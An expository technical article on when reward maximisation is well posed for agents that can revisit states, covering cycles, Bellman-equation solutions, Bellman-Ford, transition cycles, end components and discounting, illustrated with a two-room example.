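# When reward maximisation is well posed for agents that can revisit states

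## What makes a reward objective well posed?

Reward maximisation is the standard way to specify what a planner, a controller or a learning agent should do. A designer assigns a number, the reward, to each step the agent can take, and an algorithm looks for the way of acting that collects the most reward over time. Dynamic programming, operations research and reinforcement learning (in which the agent learns by trial and error) all use this approach. It works only if the rewards have a well-defined sum. An agent that can return to a state it has already visited can collect the same rewards again, so its total may grow without limit, oscillate forever, or converge only under certain conditions.

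### States, policies and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Objectives* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, models Tetris this way: the state is the board configuration, the actions are left, right, drop and none, and the reward can be the number of rows that a move clears. The designer chooses the reward separately from the dynamics, so the same game could instead have a large negative reward for losing and zero for everything else.

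A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state; other policies may also take account of the time or the past, and any policy may toss a coin. One run under a policy produces a sequence of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the return is their sum. Because chance may enter, policies are compared by their expected return. The value of state s under policy π is

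V^π(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … | start in s, follow π],

and the best value V*(s) is the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds, or +∞ if there is no such number. Many models multiply each reward by a discount factor γ < 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 1, as in the formula above, a reward counts in full however late it comes.

A return equals the first reward plus the return from the next state onwards. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, turns this fact into a condition on values:

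V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Each state has one such equation, so a problem with n states gives n equations in n unknowns. If their solution is V*, a planner needs to look only one step ahead, because V* already accounts for the rewards that can follow.

An objective is well posed if every policy under comparison has a defined, finite value and one of these policies is best.

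### Two rooms and an exit

A small example shows most of what can go wrong. An agent starts in room A, where its only move is to room B, for a reward of 2. From B it can return to A for a reward of b, or exit for a reward of 10, which ends the task. A cycle is a path that ends where it began, and its cycle value is the sum of the rewards for one lap. The cycle from A to B and back has a value of 2 + b.

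An agent that makes n laps and then leaves collects 12 + n(2 + b) in total. An agent that leaves with probability p on each visit to B makes 1/p − 1 laps on average, so its expected total is 12 + (1/p − 1)(2 + b). Substituting V(A) = 2 + V(B) into the Bellman equation for B gives V(B) = max[10, V(B) + 2 + b]. The solutions to this equation depend on whether 2 + b is negative, zero or positive.

| b | Cycle value | Total for n laps, then exit | Running total if the agent never leaves | Bellman equation at B | Finite solutions for V(B) |
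|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 12 + n | 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, … (rises to +∞) | V(B) = max[10, V(B) + 1] | none |
| −2 | 0 | 12 | 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … (no limit) | V(B) = max[10, V(B)] | every number from 10 upwards |
| −3 | −1 | 12 − n | 2, −1, 1, −2, 0, … (falls to −∞) | V(B) = max[10, V(B) − 1] | 10 only |

With b = −3, the objective is well posed if the comparison is limited to policies with finite value. Stationary policies that leave with some probability p > 0 have value 13 − 1/p from A. This is always finite and is highest at p = 1, where the agent leaves at once and collects 12. Never leaving has value −∞. A maximiser would not choose it, but a strict definition has to exclude it from the comparison because its value is not finite.

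### Four ways to fail

With b = −1 the best value is infinite. The main problem is that this value cannot rank the policies that attain it. Van Roy observes that an infinite sum of rewards is typically ±∞ or undefined, and that very many runs may score +∞. A policy that leaves on its first visit to B with probability 0.99, and otherwise circles forever, has an expected total of 0.99 × 12 + 0.01 × ∞ = +∞. It therefore ties with a policy that never leaves, although the two behave differently in 99% of runs. The best value would also stay the same if the exit reward rose from 10 to ten million, or if the reward for moving from A to B rose from 2 to 200.

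With b = −2, the running total of an agent that never leaves alternates between 2 and 0, so it has no limit. Theorists often handle this by convention. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2016) defines a policy's cost as the upper limit of its finite-horizon costs, because an ordinary limit may not exist. For rewards, the sign is reversed and this becomes the lower limit, so circling from A has the value 0. The choice between lower and upper limit doesn't affect which policy is best here, because leaving brings 12, which is more than either 0 or 2. But it would if the exit reward were −1, because leaving at once would then bring a total of 1, which is better than circling under the lower limit and worse under the upper limit.

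With randomness, a total can also be undefined because the expected gains and expected losses are both infinite, and ∞ − ∞ has no value. Feinberg's survey chapter *Total Reward Criteria* rules this out with the General Convergence Condition, which requires the positive rewards alone to have a finite expected sum for every policy and starting state. The total may still be −∞, but it is always defined. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The two rooms with b = −3 violate it, since an agent that circles for ever collects infinitely many rewards of 2, yet its running total goes to −∞.

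An objective may also have a supremum that no policy attains. Van Roy gives a one-step example in which only the set of actions is infinite. There is a single state, the actions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action a earns a reward of 1 − 1/a. Each action earns less than the next, and none earns 1.

A harder case is the blackmailer's dilemma in MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 17* (2015). At each step a blackmailer demands and receives an amount u, greater than 0 and at most 1, and with probability u² the victim then refuses to pay again, which ends the process. Under a constant demand the value satisfies V = u + (1 − u²)V, so V = 1/u. Every constant demand has a finite value and ends the process with probability 1, but a smaller demand is always better and a demand of 0 is not allowed, so no stationary policy is best. A policy that changes with time can do better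 than all of them. If the demand at step k is proportional to 1/(k + 1), with a small enough starting amount, the demands sum to infinity and the victim has a positive probability of never refusing. The expected total is then infinite, so the problem of ties returns.

Both examples need infinitely many actions. If there are finitely many states and actions and every policy has a finite value, an optimal policy always exists. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) takes this result from Martin Puterman's textbook. The paper also points out that bounded rewards are enough to make values well defined in the discounted and average-reward settings, but in the undiscounted total-reward setting, finite values must be assumed explicitly.

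The remaining failure is that the Bellman equation can have wrong solutions even when the objective itself is in order, with a finite value for every policy and a best policy among them. MIT OpenCourseWare gives about the smallest possible example. In terms of rewards, an agent in a single room can wait, for a reward of 0, or leave, for a reward of c. With c = 10, waiting for ever is worth 0 and leaving is worth 10, so the best value is 10. But the Bellman equation is V = max[V, 10], and any V of 10 or more solves it. The two rooms produce the same equation at b = −2. A planner that accepted the solution V(B) = 50, and hence V(A) = 52, would value going back at −2 + 52 = 50 and leaving at only 10, so it would never leave.

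The false solutions can differ from the true values by different amounts in different states. In an example from *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), an agent has two states, x and y. Staying gives a reward of 0 and switching gives −1. The total reward is minus the number of switches, so it is always defined (it is −∞ if the agent switches for ever), and the best value is 0 in both states. But every pair of values that differ by at most 1 solves the Bellman equation. One such solution assigns 0 to x and 1 to y, which makes y look better than x even though they are equally good.

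The equation may also have no finite solution, as with b = −1. *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium* (2026), which models drivers' route choices without discounting, notes this possibility and adds assumptions to exclude it, including that at least one policy reaches the destination with bounded values. The true best values may also fail to satisfy the equation. Bertsekas and Yu (2013) show in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* that this can happen when a cycle's total reward is zero or positive.

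### Why a fixed last step removes these failures

Suppose the task has finitely many states and actions and always stops after T steps. If every reward is between −R and R, the total reward is between −T × R and T × R, so every policy has a defined, finite value.

Backward induction finds the best policy. With no steps left, every state has value 0. With one step left, a state's value is the largest reward available there. With k steps left, it is the maximum, over actions, of the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state with k − 1 steps left. Each maximum is over finitely many numbers, so some action attains it. The values are unique because each depends only on values already computed, whereas V(B) in the two-room example depended on itself.

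In the two rooms with b = −1, the calculation begins as follows.

| Steps left | Value of A | Value of B | Best action in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | leave |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | leave |
| 3 | 12 | 11 | go back |
| 4 | 13 | 11 | go back |
| 5 | 13 | 12 | go back |

The best action in B depends on the number of steps left, so a policy that depends only on the room is no longer enough. One remedy is to include the time remaining in the state, as Van Roy does in a model of a vendor who sells concert tickets, where the state also records the number of unsold tickets. Since the time remaining only decreases, no state can recur before the concert, and afterwards all rewards are zero. A fixed last step thus removes the cycles, even if the agent returns to the same room. Conversely, a finite problem whose states can never recur always has a last step, because with n states a run has at most n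 − 1 moves.

The same limit on the number of steps can hold in a graph with cycles. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) explains that, under an assumption about the cycles, a shortest path through a network of |V| nodes uses at most |V| − 1 links. Bellman's 1958 method can therefore solve a problem that appears open-ended by backward induction over a finite number of steps.

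A finite number of steps does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists when there are infinitely many actions, as the one-step example with reward 1 − 1/a shows. However, Feinberg notes that in a problem with N steps, a planner can choose an action at each step whose value is within ε/N of the supremum, and the resulting policy's total reward is then within ε of the supremum.

### Well posed but unintended

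A well-posed objective can still have a best policy that doesn't do what the designer wanted. In the two-room example, the designer might have added the exit reward to make the agent leave promptly. With 100 steps and b = −1, leaving at once earns 12, and circling for all 100 steps earns 50. The best policy makes 49 laps, which take 98 steps, and leaves on the last step, for a total of 61.

A bounded objective can also be too weak to express a preference. Suppose a robot in a maze earns 1 for escaping and 0 for everything else, without discounting. Every policy that is sure to escape eventually has value 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. The tied values are finite and the objective is mathematically sound, but it leaves out the designer's preference for speed. In chess, a reward for each captured piece may lead a program to take pieces and lose the game, even though the total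 reward is finite because the game ends.

An objective can also be ill posed even though its reward matches the designer's purpose. Suppose a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. This reward matches the designer's goal of never letting the pole fall. But a controller that always keeps the pole up forever has an infinite expected total, and so does one that keeps it up forever half the time and drops it immediately the other half, so the total can't distinguish them. Changing how the rewards add up, for instance by discounting them, can fix this problem, but an objective that rewards the wrong behaviour needs a different reward.

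## When do cycles make total reward infinite or undefined?

In the two rooms, the sign of the cycle value 2 + b determines whether the undiscounted total reward has an upper limit. The same rule holds in every finite graph where each move has only one possible outcome. The rule must be modified when moves have random outcomes, because the agent may be unable to stay on a cycle with positive value, or chance may send it sometimes round a positive cycle and sometimes round a negative one.

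### The sign rule without chance

Suppose a finite graph has a reward on every move, a starting state and a goal that ends the task. Suppose also that some state lies on a cycle whose rewards sum to c > 0, and that the agent can reach this state from the start and the goal from this state. Let p be the total reward on a path from the start to the state, and q the total on a path from the state to the goal. An agent that makes n laps of the cycle collects p + nc + q, which exceeds any given number when n is large enough, so the best total is infinite. If the agent need not reach the goal, it can circle forever, and its running total tends to +∞.

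Now suppose no such cycle has a positive value. If a route to the goal visits a state twice, the part between the two visits is a cycle with a value of zero or less, so cutting it out leaves a shorter route with at least as high a total. Repeating this eventually leaves a route that visits no state twice. With n states, such a route has at most n − 1 moves. There are only finitely many of these routes, so one of them has the highest total of any route to the goal.

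The condition that the agent can get from the cycle to the goal matters when the task requires the agent to exit. Suppose that b = −3 and that room B also has a trapdoor to a cellar, where the agent earns 1 per step for ever and cannot get out. The best total is still 12 if the agent is required to exit, but infinite if it isn't.

### How the Bellman-Ford algorithm finds a positive cycle

A graph can have far too many cycles to check one by one. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, which dates from the 1950s, avoids this by computing D(k, v), the best total on any route from the start to state v with at most k moves. It begins with D(0, start) = 0 and −∞ for every other state. Round k then applies

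D(k, v) = max[ D(k − 1, v), max over moves u → v of D(k − 1, u) + r(u, v) ].

If the agent cannot reach a positive cycle, the best routes need at most n − 1 moves, so round n changes nothing. If a value rises in round n, the route that produced it has exactly n moves, so it visits some state twice. The loop between these visits must have a positive value, because otherwise removing it would have given a total at least as good in an earlier round. To recover the loop, the algorithm records which move produced each maximum.

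The algorithm can't miss a reachable positive cycle either. If round n changes nothing, then D(u) + r(u, v) ≤ D(v) for every move from u to v on a reachable cycle. Adding these inequalities around the cycle cancels the D terms, so the cycle's rewards sum to at most zero.

The two rooms and the exit make three states, so round 3 decides. Each cell gives the values of A, B and the exit.

| Round | b = −1 | b = −2 | b = −3 |
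|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, −∞, −∞ | 0, −∞, −∞ | 0, −∞, −∞ |
| 1 | 0, 2, −∞ | 0, 2, −∞ | 0, 2, −∞ |
| 2 | 1, 2, 12 | 0, 2, 12 | 0, 2, 12 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 12 | 0, 2, 12 | 0, 2, 12 |

With b = −1, the value of B rises from 2 to 3 in the last round. The route that gives this value is A, B, A, B, which contains the cycle from A to B and back, whose total reward is 1. With b = −2, the cycle's total reward is zero and no value changes in the last round, so the algorithm does not report it. If the agent must reach the goal, a backward search from the goal should first remove the states that have no route to it. Otherwise, the algorithm will report the cellar, which is one of those states.

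With m moves in the graph, n rounds take about n × m updates. Shortest-path researchers, who minimise total weight and so look for negative cycles, took decades to improve on this. *Algorithm Engineering of SSSP With Negative Edge Weights* (2025) notes that Bellman-Ford remained unbeaten for a long time, and that until very recently no known algorithm ran in time close to proportional to the size of the graph. *Faster Negative-Weight Shortest Paths and Directed Low-Diameter Decompositions* (2025) gives a randomised algorithm that, with high probability, finds either the best routes or a profitable cycle. It takes time of order (m + n log log n) × log(nW) × log n × log log n, where W, in terms of rewards, is the largest positive reward.

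### The value of a zero cycle depends on a convention

With b = −2, the running total 2, 0, 2, 0, … has an upper limit (lim sup) of 2 and a lower limit (lim inf) of 0. A third option is to average the first n running totals. These averages are 2, 1, 4/3, 1, 6/5, …, and they converge to 1 as n grows.

Authors handle this case in different ways. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, consider rewards that alternate between +1 and −1 and conclude that the value does not exist. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) takes the lower limit and states that this choice is arbitrary. Dufour and Genadot (2017), in *On the expected total reward with unbounded returns for Markov decision processes*, add up the gains and losses separately and set ∞ − ∞ to −∞.

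If leaving B earns e instead of 10, an agent that leaves at once collects 2 + e. The values of e for which circling is better then depend on the convention.

| Convention | Value of circling from A | Circling beats leaving if |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0 | e < −2 |
| Average of running totals | 1 | e < −1 |
| Upper limit | 2 | e < 0 |
| Gains minus losses, with ∞ − ∞ = −∞ | −∞ | never |

For any e between −2 and 0, the best policy therefore depends on the convention. Nothing about the rooms determines which convention is right, so a designer who cares which policy is best has to choose a convention deliberately or change the rewards. Averaged sums can also serve as an objective for tasks that never end, and *A Nested Family of k-total Effective Rewards for Positional Games* (2014) places total reward one level above the long-run average in a hierarchy of such criteria.

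### Separating gains from losses

With chance, splitting a policy's value into two parts shows when the expected total makes sense:

V₊(s) = E[ sum of max(r, 0) over all steps ],
V₋(s) = E[ sum of max(−r, 0) over all steps ].

V₊ is the expected sum of all gains and V₋ the expected sum of all losses. Each adds up numbers that are never negative, so each has a limit, possibly +∞. If both are finite, the value is V₊ − V₋. If only V₊ is infinite, the value is +∞, and if only V₋ is infinite, it is −∞.

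If the expected total of the positive rewards, V₊, and the expected total size of the negative rewards, V₋, are both infinite, V₊ − V₋ is undefined. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms that it can never leave. One room gives a reward of +1 per step and the other −1. With a fair coin, the expected running total is 0 after any number of steps, although the running total goes to +∞ in half the runs and to −∞ in the other half. If the agent instead has a 51% chance of entering the first room, the expected running total after t steps in the room is 0.02t, which goes to +∞. V₊ and V₋ are infinite with either coin, so their values don't distinguish the two cases.

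The total reward can still be defined when its positive and negative parts are both infinite, as the two rooms showed with b = −3. Liu and Koenig give an example in which rewards alternate between +2 and −1, as they do when circling with b = −1, and the running total rises to +∞. Under Dufour and Genadot's convention, the same run would be worth −∞.

Liu and Koenig give two conditions, taken from Puterman's textbook, that together guarantee a finite best value. V₊ must be finite for every policy, and from every state V₋ must be finite for at least one policy. The condition on V₊ is stricter because a maximiser can avoid a policy with infinite losses, but a single policy with infinite gains makes the best value infinite or undefined. In a finite problem, it is enough to check the deterministic stationary policies, and there are finitely many of these.

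### Recurrent states must pay nothing

*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* assumes that V₊ and V₋ are both finite for every policy and every starting state, and derives a strict consequence for recurrent states. A state is recurrent under a policy if the agent, once there, returns with probability 1, and transient otherwise.

An agent that starts in a recurrent state returns to it with probability 1 after each visit, so it visits the state infinitely often. If the policy sometimes takes an action there that has a positive reward, every visit adds the same expected gain to V₊, which is then infinite. Similarly, an action with a negative reward makes V₋ infinite. If V₊ and V₋ are both finite, every action that the policy uses in a recurrent state must therefore have a reward of exactly 0.

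This holds only if the total gains and the total losses are both finite. With b = −2, both rooms are recurrent and give rewards of 2 and −2, so circling for ever produces infinite gains and infinite losses, yet its value under the lower limit is 0.

Since recurrent states contribute nothing, the whole value comes from transient states. Let T be the matrix of transition probabilities between transient states, and r the vector of expected rewards in them. The spectral radius of T (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1, so repeated multiplication by T shrinks to zero, and the value is

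V = r + Tr + T²r + … = (I − T)⁻¹ r.

In the two rooms, a policy that leaves B with probability p on each visit makes both rooms transient. The eigenvalues of T are +√(1 − p) and −√(1 − p), and the agent visits each room 1/p times on average. As p approaches 0, the spectral radius approaches 1 and the expected number of visits grows without limit. At p = 0, both rooms become recurrent and the formula no longer applies.

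The assumption is easy to meet in some settings. According to the paper, training methods for large language models often assign one finite reward at the end of each sequence, which keeps V₊ and V₋ finite.

Liu and Koenig consider requiring only that at least one of V₊ and V₋ be finite for each policy and state. Within each group of recurrent states that the agent can circulate among, the rewards must then be all zero, or include some positive and no negative rewards, or include some negative and no positive rewards. Under one policy, the agent also cannot have a chance of reaching both a group with positive rewards and a group with negative rewards from the same state, because V₊ and V₋ would then both be infinite, as with the coin toss above.

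### A positive cycle with a forced exit

Suppose that a game pays 1 per round, and that after each round there is a 10% chance that it ends, whatever the agent does. The agent can go round a cycle worth +1, and without chance the sign rule would give an infinite total. But the probability of still playing in round n is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected total is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The agent has about a 0.003% chance of reaching the hundredth round. No choice of action can keep it on the cycle, so the cycle cannot produce an infinite total reward.

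In any finite problem with a stationary policy, the expected total reward from transient states is finite. Liu and Koenig note that the probability that the agent is still in a transient state falls geometrically with time, whereas rewards accumulate only linearly.

If the designer applies a curved utility function to the total reward, a policy that earns more for every possible length of run need not have higher expected utility. In an example from the same paper, the agent receives a reward of −1 per step under one policy and −2 per step under another, and each step reaches the goal with probability 1/2. The expected totals are −2 and −4. Suppose a total of w has utility −(1/2)^w. Under the first policy, a run of t steps has utility −2ᵗ and probability 1/2ᵗ, so every possible length contributes −1 and the expected utility is −∞. The second policy also has expected utility −∞, so the two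 tie.

### Transition cycles

Even when the agent can keep going for ever, the sign of a single cycle's total reward may not show whether it gains by doing so. For example, a hall has an exit and a lottery that sends the agent to a winning room with probability 1/3 and to a losing room with probability 2/3. The only move from either room is back to the hall, for a reward of w from the winning room and −1 from the losing room. If w = 1, the cycle through the winning room has a positive total reward, but the agent can't choose that cycle. Three draws bring one win and two losses on average, for an expected total of 1 − 2 = −1. If w = 3, the expected total over three draws is 3 − 2 = +1, so the agent gains on average by playing even though most draws lose.

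Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, capture this with what they call a transition cycle. It assigns to each action a number x(a) ≥ 0, which stands for how often the agent takes the action. In every state apart from the target, departures must balance expected arrivals:

sum of x(a) over actions available in s = sum over all actions of P(s | a) × x(a).

The value of a transition cycle is the sum of r(a) × x(a). For the lottery, x is 3 for the draw, 1 for the return from the winning room and 2 for the return from the losing room, so the value is w − 2. When moves have no random outcomes, an ordinary cycle is a transition cycle with x = 1 on each of its moves. The game with the 10% exit has no transition cycle except x = 0, because the balance condition requires x = 0.9x.

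Since the conditions and the value are all linear in x, a linear program can search for a positive transition cycle by maximising the sum of r(a) × x(a) subject to the balance conditions, with the x(a) adding up to at most 1. The limit of 1 stops the program from scaling a cycle up indefinitely. If the maximum is 0, there is no positive transition cycle. In the lottery with w = 3, the maximum is 1/6, which is the average reward per move. With w = 1 it is 0, but Bellman-Ford, run on the same graph without the probabilities, would wrongly identify the winning cycle as a source of unlimited reward.

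The theorem of Guillot and Stauffer has two conditions, here in terms of rewards:

- every state has a path to the target, and
- no transition cycle has a positive value.

Under these conditions, some stationary, deterministic policy is optimal among all policies with a finite expected number of steps, including those that use the whole history or choose actions at random. The conditions cover more problems than the earlier ones based on proper policies, which reach the goal with probability 1 from every state.

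The proof uses the same numbers x(a). For a policy with a finite expected duration, let x(a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a. Expected departures then equal expected arrivals in every state except the starting state, where they exceed arrivals by 1. The expected total reward is the sum of r(a) × x(a), so maximising this sum over all x that satisfy these equations gives an upper bound on the expected total of any such policy. Adding a transition cycle to x leaves the equations satisfied, so the bound is infinite if some transition cycle has positive total reward. If none does, Guillot and Stauffer show that every solution is a weighted average of solutions that belong to stationary, non-random policies, plus a transition cycle whose total reward is at most zero. There are finitely many such policies, so one of them attains the bound.

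Before applying the test, a planner has to remove states that no permitted run can use. The cellar under room B is a transition cycle worth +1 per step, but a policy that must reach the exit can never enter it. Guillot and Stauffer remove every state with no path to the target, together with every action that might lead to such a state, and then repeat the check because deleting an action may cut off another state from the target. Even an action in B with a reward of 50 and only a 1% chance of dropping the agent into the cellar would have to be removed, because using it once would leave a 1% chance of never reaching the exit. The planner also has to remove states that the agent cannot reach from the start, because a positive transition cycle among them would make the linear program unbounded even though no run could collect the reward.

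### End components

Another approach is to look for end components, which are sets of states and actions within which the agent can remain for ever and can reach every state from every other. The hall and its two side rooms form one if the agent never uses the exit, but the game with the 10% exit does not, because the agent cannot be sure of staying in it. Under any policy, a run that never ends will eventually use only the states and actions of a single end component, with probability 1.

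*Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2018) classifies end components by what can happen to the running total of rewards inside them, when all rewards are whole numbers.

- In a pumping component, some policy makes the total go to +∞ with probability 1. This is possible exactly when the best long-run average reward per step is positive.
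- In a gambling component, the best average is 0, and some policy with this average makes the total swing beyond every positive and every negative number.
- In a zero component, every cycle is worth 0, so the total stays within fixed bounds.

A component is weight-divergent if some policy ensures, with probability 1, that the total reward exceeds every threshold at some time, even if it later falls. Pumping and gambling components are both weight-divergent.

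To test a component, the algorithm of Baier and colleagues first computes the best average reward per step. The component is weight-divergent if this average is positive and is not if it is negative. If the average is 0, the algorithm examines the cycles that an optimal stationary policy uses. If one of them is positive, another must be negative to balance it, and the component is gambling. If all of them are worth 0, the component might still be gambling under a different policy, so the algorithm removes the zero cycles and tests what remains. Each pass leaves fewer actions, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

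In the two-room example with b = −2, the algorithm can remove the zero cycle because every route from A to B has the same total, 2, however many laps it includes. It can choose B as a reference state, keep a direct move from A to B worth 2, and delete the move back. If the cycle also had exits from A, the algorithm would move them to B and reduce their rewards by 2. The resulting graph has no cycle and the same best total of 12. The Bellman equation at B becomes V(B) = 10, so the false solutions above 10 disappear.

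Baier and colleagues then prove a sign rule for problems with chance. Suppose that the agent can reach every state from the start and the goal from every state. The best expected total on arrival, over all policies that reach the goal with probability 1, is finite exactly when there is no weight-divergent end component. The proof that such a component makes the total infinite resembles the argument about laps. The agent goes to the component, stays until its total is at least R, and then heads for the goal. The agent may not reach the component, and the journey to the goal may lower its total, but the chance of reaching the component and the expected loss on the journey don't depend on R, so the expected total grows without limit as R increases.

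### A fair game with an unbounded total

The two theorems seem to contradict each other in a simple case. An agent can leave a game for a reward of 0 or play a round, in which it wins 1 or loses 1 with equal probability. It can play as many rounds as it likes, and there is no limit on its losses. If winning and losing lead to separate states, and the agent receives the 1 or −1 on the only move back from each, then every action has a certain reward, as both theorems require.

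Suppose that the agent plays until it is ahead by K and then leaves. To find its chance of success, first let it also stop if it falls behind by M, and let q be the probability that it reaches K before −M. The game is fair, so the expected total at the stop is 0:

qK − (1 − q)M = 0, and hence q = M/(K + M).

As M grows, q approaches 1, so an agent without a debt limit reaches K with probability 1 and leaves with a total of exactly K. Since K can be any number, the best expected total is unbounded, even though every round has a mean of zero. A single policy can even have an infinite expected total. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin until the first head, which comes on toss j, and then plays until it is ahead by 2ʲ. It is sure to leave. Each possible j has probability 1/2ʲ, so it contributes 2ʲ × 1/2ʲ = 1 to the expected total, and the sum over all j is infinite.

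The game is a gambling component, so this agrees with the theorem of Baier and colleagues, who give a similar example. They also point out that no finite-memory policy can guarantee every threshold. The agent must remember its score, which may become arbitrarily low before it recovers.

The test for transition cycles gives a different answer. One winning round and one losing round form a transition cycle with value 1 − 1 = 0. No transition cycle has positive value, so the theorem of Guillot and Stauffer applies and the best value is 0. The answers differ because the tests admit different policies. Under a policy with a finite expected number of rounds, the expected numbers of wins and losses are finite and equal, so they cancel. Playing until ahead by K takes an infinite expected number of rounds. With a debt limit of M, the expected number is K × M, which grows without limit as M increases.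 For K = 10, a 99% chance of success requires a debt limit of 990 and takes 9,900 rounds on average.

So a policy can be certain to reach the goal and still take infinitely long on average. The policy that waits for K is proper in the sense that it reaches the goal with probability 1, but Guillot and Stauffer's stricter definition excludes it.

The value of this policy also depends on whether one takes the average or the limit first. Its expected final total is K, but after any fixed number of rounds, the expected running total is 0, counting both agents that have left and agents that remain. With K = 1, about 92% of agents have left with a profit of 1 after 100 rounds, and the other 8% are behind by 11.6 on average, so the average over all agents is 0. As the number of rounds grows, fewer agents remain but their average loss rises, which keeps the expected total at 0. Liu and Koenig define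 value as the limit of these expected running totals, which gives 0 for every K. V₊ and V₋ are both infinite, so their difference is undefined.

The table compares the two theorems for a problem with one end component, which the agent can reach from the start and leave for the goal.

| Best average reward per step | Can the total exceed every threshold with probability 1? | Best expected total with finite expected duration | Best expected total if the agent only has to reach the goal with probability 1 |
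|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (pumping) | yes | infinite | infinite |
| Zero, gambling possible | yes | finite | infinite |
| Zero, gambling impossible | no | finite | finite |
| Negative | no | finite | finite |

The theorems give different answers only for gambling, where the infinite value requires both unlimited time and unlimited debt. If the agent has to stop after a million rounds, or as soon as its debt reaches a million, no policy in the fair game has an expected total above 0, and leaving immediately gives 0. So 0 is the more useful answer for any task with such a limit.

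## What does discounting guarantee?

A deadline bounds the best total in the fair game, and a discount factor γ < 1 does the same without fixing a last step. The return becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 after one step and about 0.05 after 50 steps.

### A bound for every policy

Suppose every reward is between −r_max and r_max. The return is then at most

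r_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_max/(1 − γ),

and at least the negative of this number. The bound holds for every single run, so it holds for every policy, including those that toss coins or use the whole history. The gains alone and the losses alone obey it too, so an expected total can never take the form ∞ − ∞. A model with finitely many states and actions has a largest reward, so it always meets the condition.

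The bound is often loose. In the two rooms r_max is 10, so the bound is 100 at γ = 0.9, but the agent can earn at most 11 when b = −1. Discounting also limits the contribution of rewards more than n steps away to at most γⁿ × r_max/(1 − γ). This is less than 1% of the bound after 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and after 459 steps at γ = 0.99.

In the fair game, discounting makes every policy worth 0. The mean reward in each round is 0, and because the discounted sum is bounded, the expected total is the sum of these means. An agent that plays until it is ahead by K still reaches that lead with probability 1. But the wins that make up for an early loss come later, so they count for less.

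### Why the Bellman equation has only one solution

Discounting also removes the false solutions. Let TV stand for the values that one Bellman update produces from a list of values V:

(TV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

A solution of the Bellman equation is a V that the update leaves unchanged. Take any two lists V and W, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. In state s, let a be the best action according to V. The maximum under W is at least as high as the value that W gives to a, so

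(TV)(s) − (TW)(s) ≤ γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − W(s′)] ≤ γd.

The rewards cancel, and a weighted average of differences cannot exceed the largest difference, d. The same limit holds with V and W exchanged, so one update shrinks the largest difference to at most γd, which makes the update a contraction. If V and W are both solutions, the update leaves them unchanged, so d is at most γd and must be 0.

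This proves that there is at most one solution. Banach's contraction theorem, as stated in *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (Toda, 2021), also guarantees that a solution exists and that repeated updates converge to it from any starting values, with an error that shrinks like γⁿ after n updates. In the two rooms with b = −2, the false values V(A) = 52 and V(B) = 50 satisfied the undiscounted equation. With γ = 0.9, one update changes them to 47 and 44.8, and after 16 updates they are exactly the correct values, 11 and 10.

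The solution is also the best value. Since V(s) is at least r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every action, any policy satisfies

V(s) ≥ E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ ] + γⁿ E[ V(state after n steps) ].

V is bounded, so the last term goes to 0 as n grows, and no policy can be worth more than V(s). A policy that always picks a maximising action turns the inequality into an equality, so it attains V(s). With finitely many actions, a maximising action always exists, so there is always a best policy that is stationary. Without discounting, the last term need not go to 0, which is why false values such as V(B) = 50 are not ruled out.

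### Discounting as a random ending

Suppose now that rewards are not discounted, but that the task ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, whatever the agent does. The agent collects the reward of step t only if the task has not ended after any of the first t − 1 steps, which has probability γᵗ⁻¹. The reward therefore adds γᵗ⁻¹ × E[rₜ] to the expected total, exactly as under discounting. The game with a 10% exit had an expected total of 10 because it is equivalent to a reward of 1 per step discounted at γ = 0.9. The task lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

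The random ending makes positive cycles harmless because the agent can never be sure of staying on one, so no end component remains in which it could accumulate rewards. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) uses the same equivalence to describe options, which are policies that an agent follows until a stopping rule interrupts them. An option that stops in state s′ with probability β(s′) is a task with a discount factor of 1 − β(s′) on arrival in s′.

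A designer can therefore interpret γ as the probability that the agent keeps running after each step. For a robot with a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, γ = 0.99 is accurate. If the robot never breaks down, the same γ makes the planner act as if there were a 1% risk of breakdown at each step.

Discounting is equivalent to a random ending only in the expected total. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 10 on every run. If rewards are undiscounted and each run has a 10% chance of ending after each step, 10% of runs have a total of 1 and about 12% have a total above 20, so an agent that cares about risk would not treat the two alike.

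### Rewards that grow along a path

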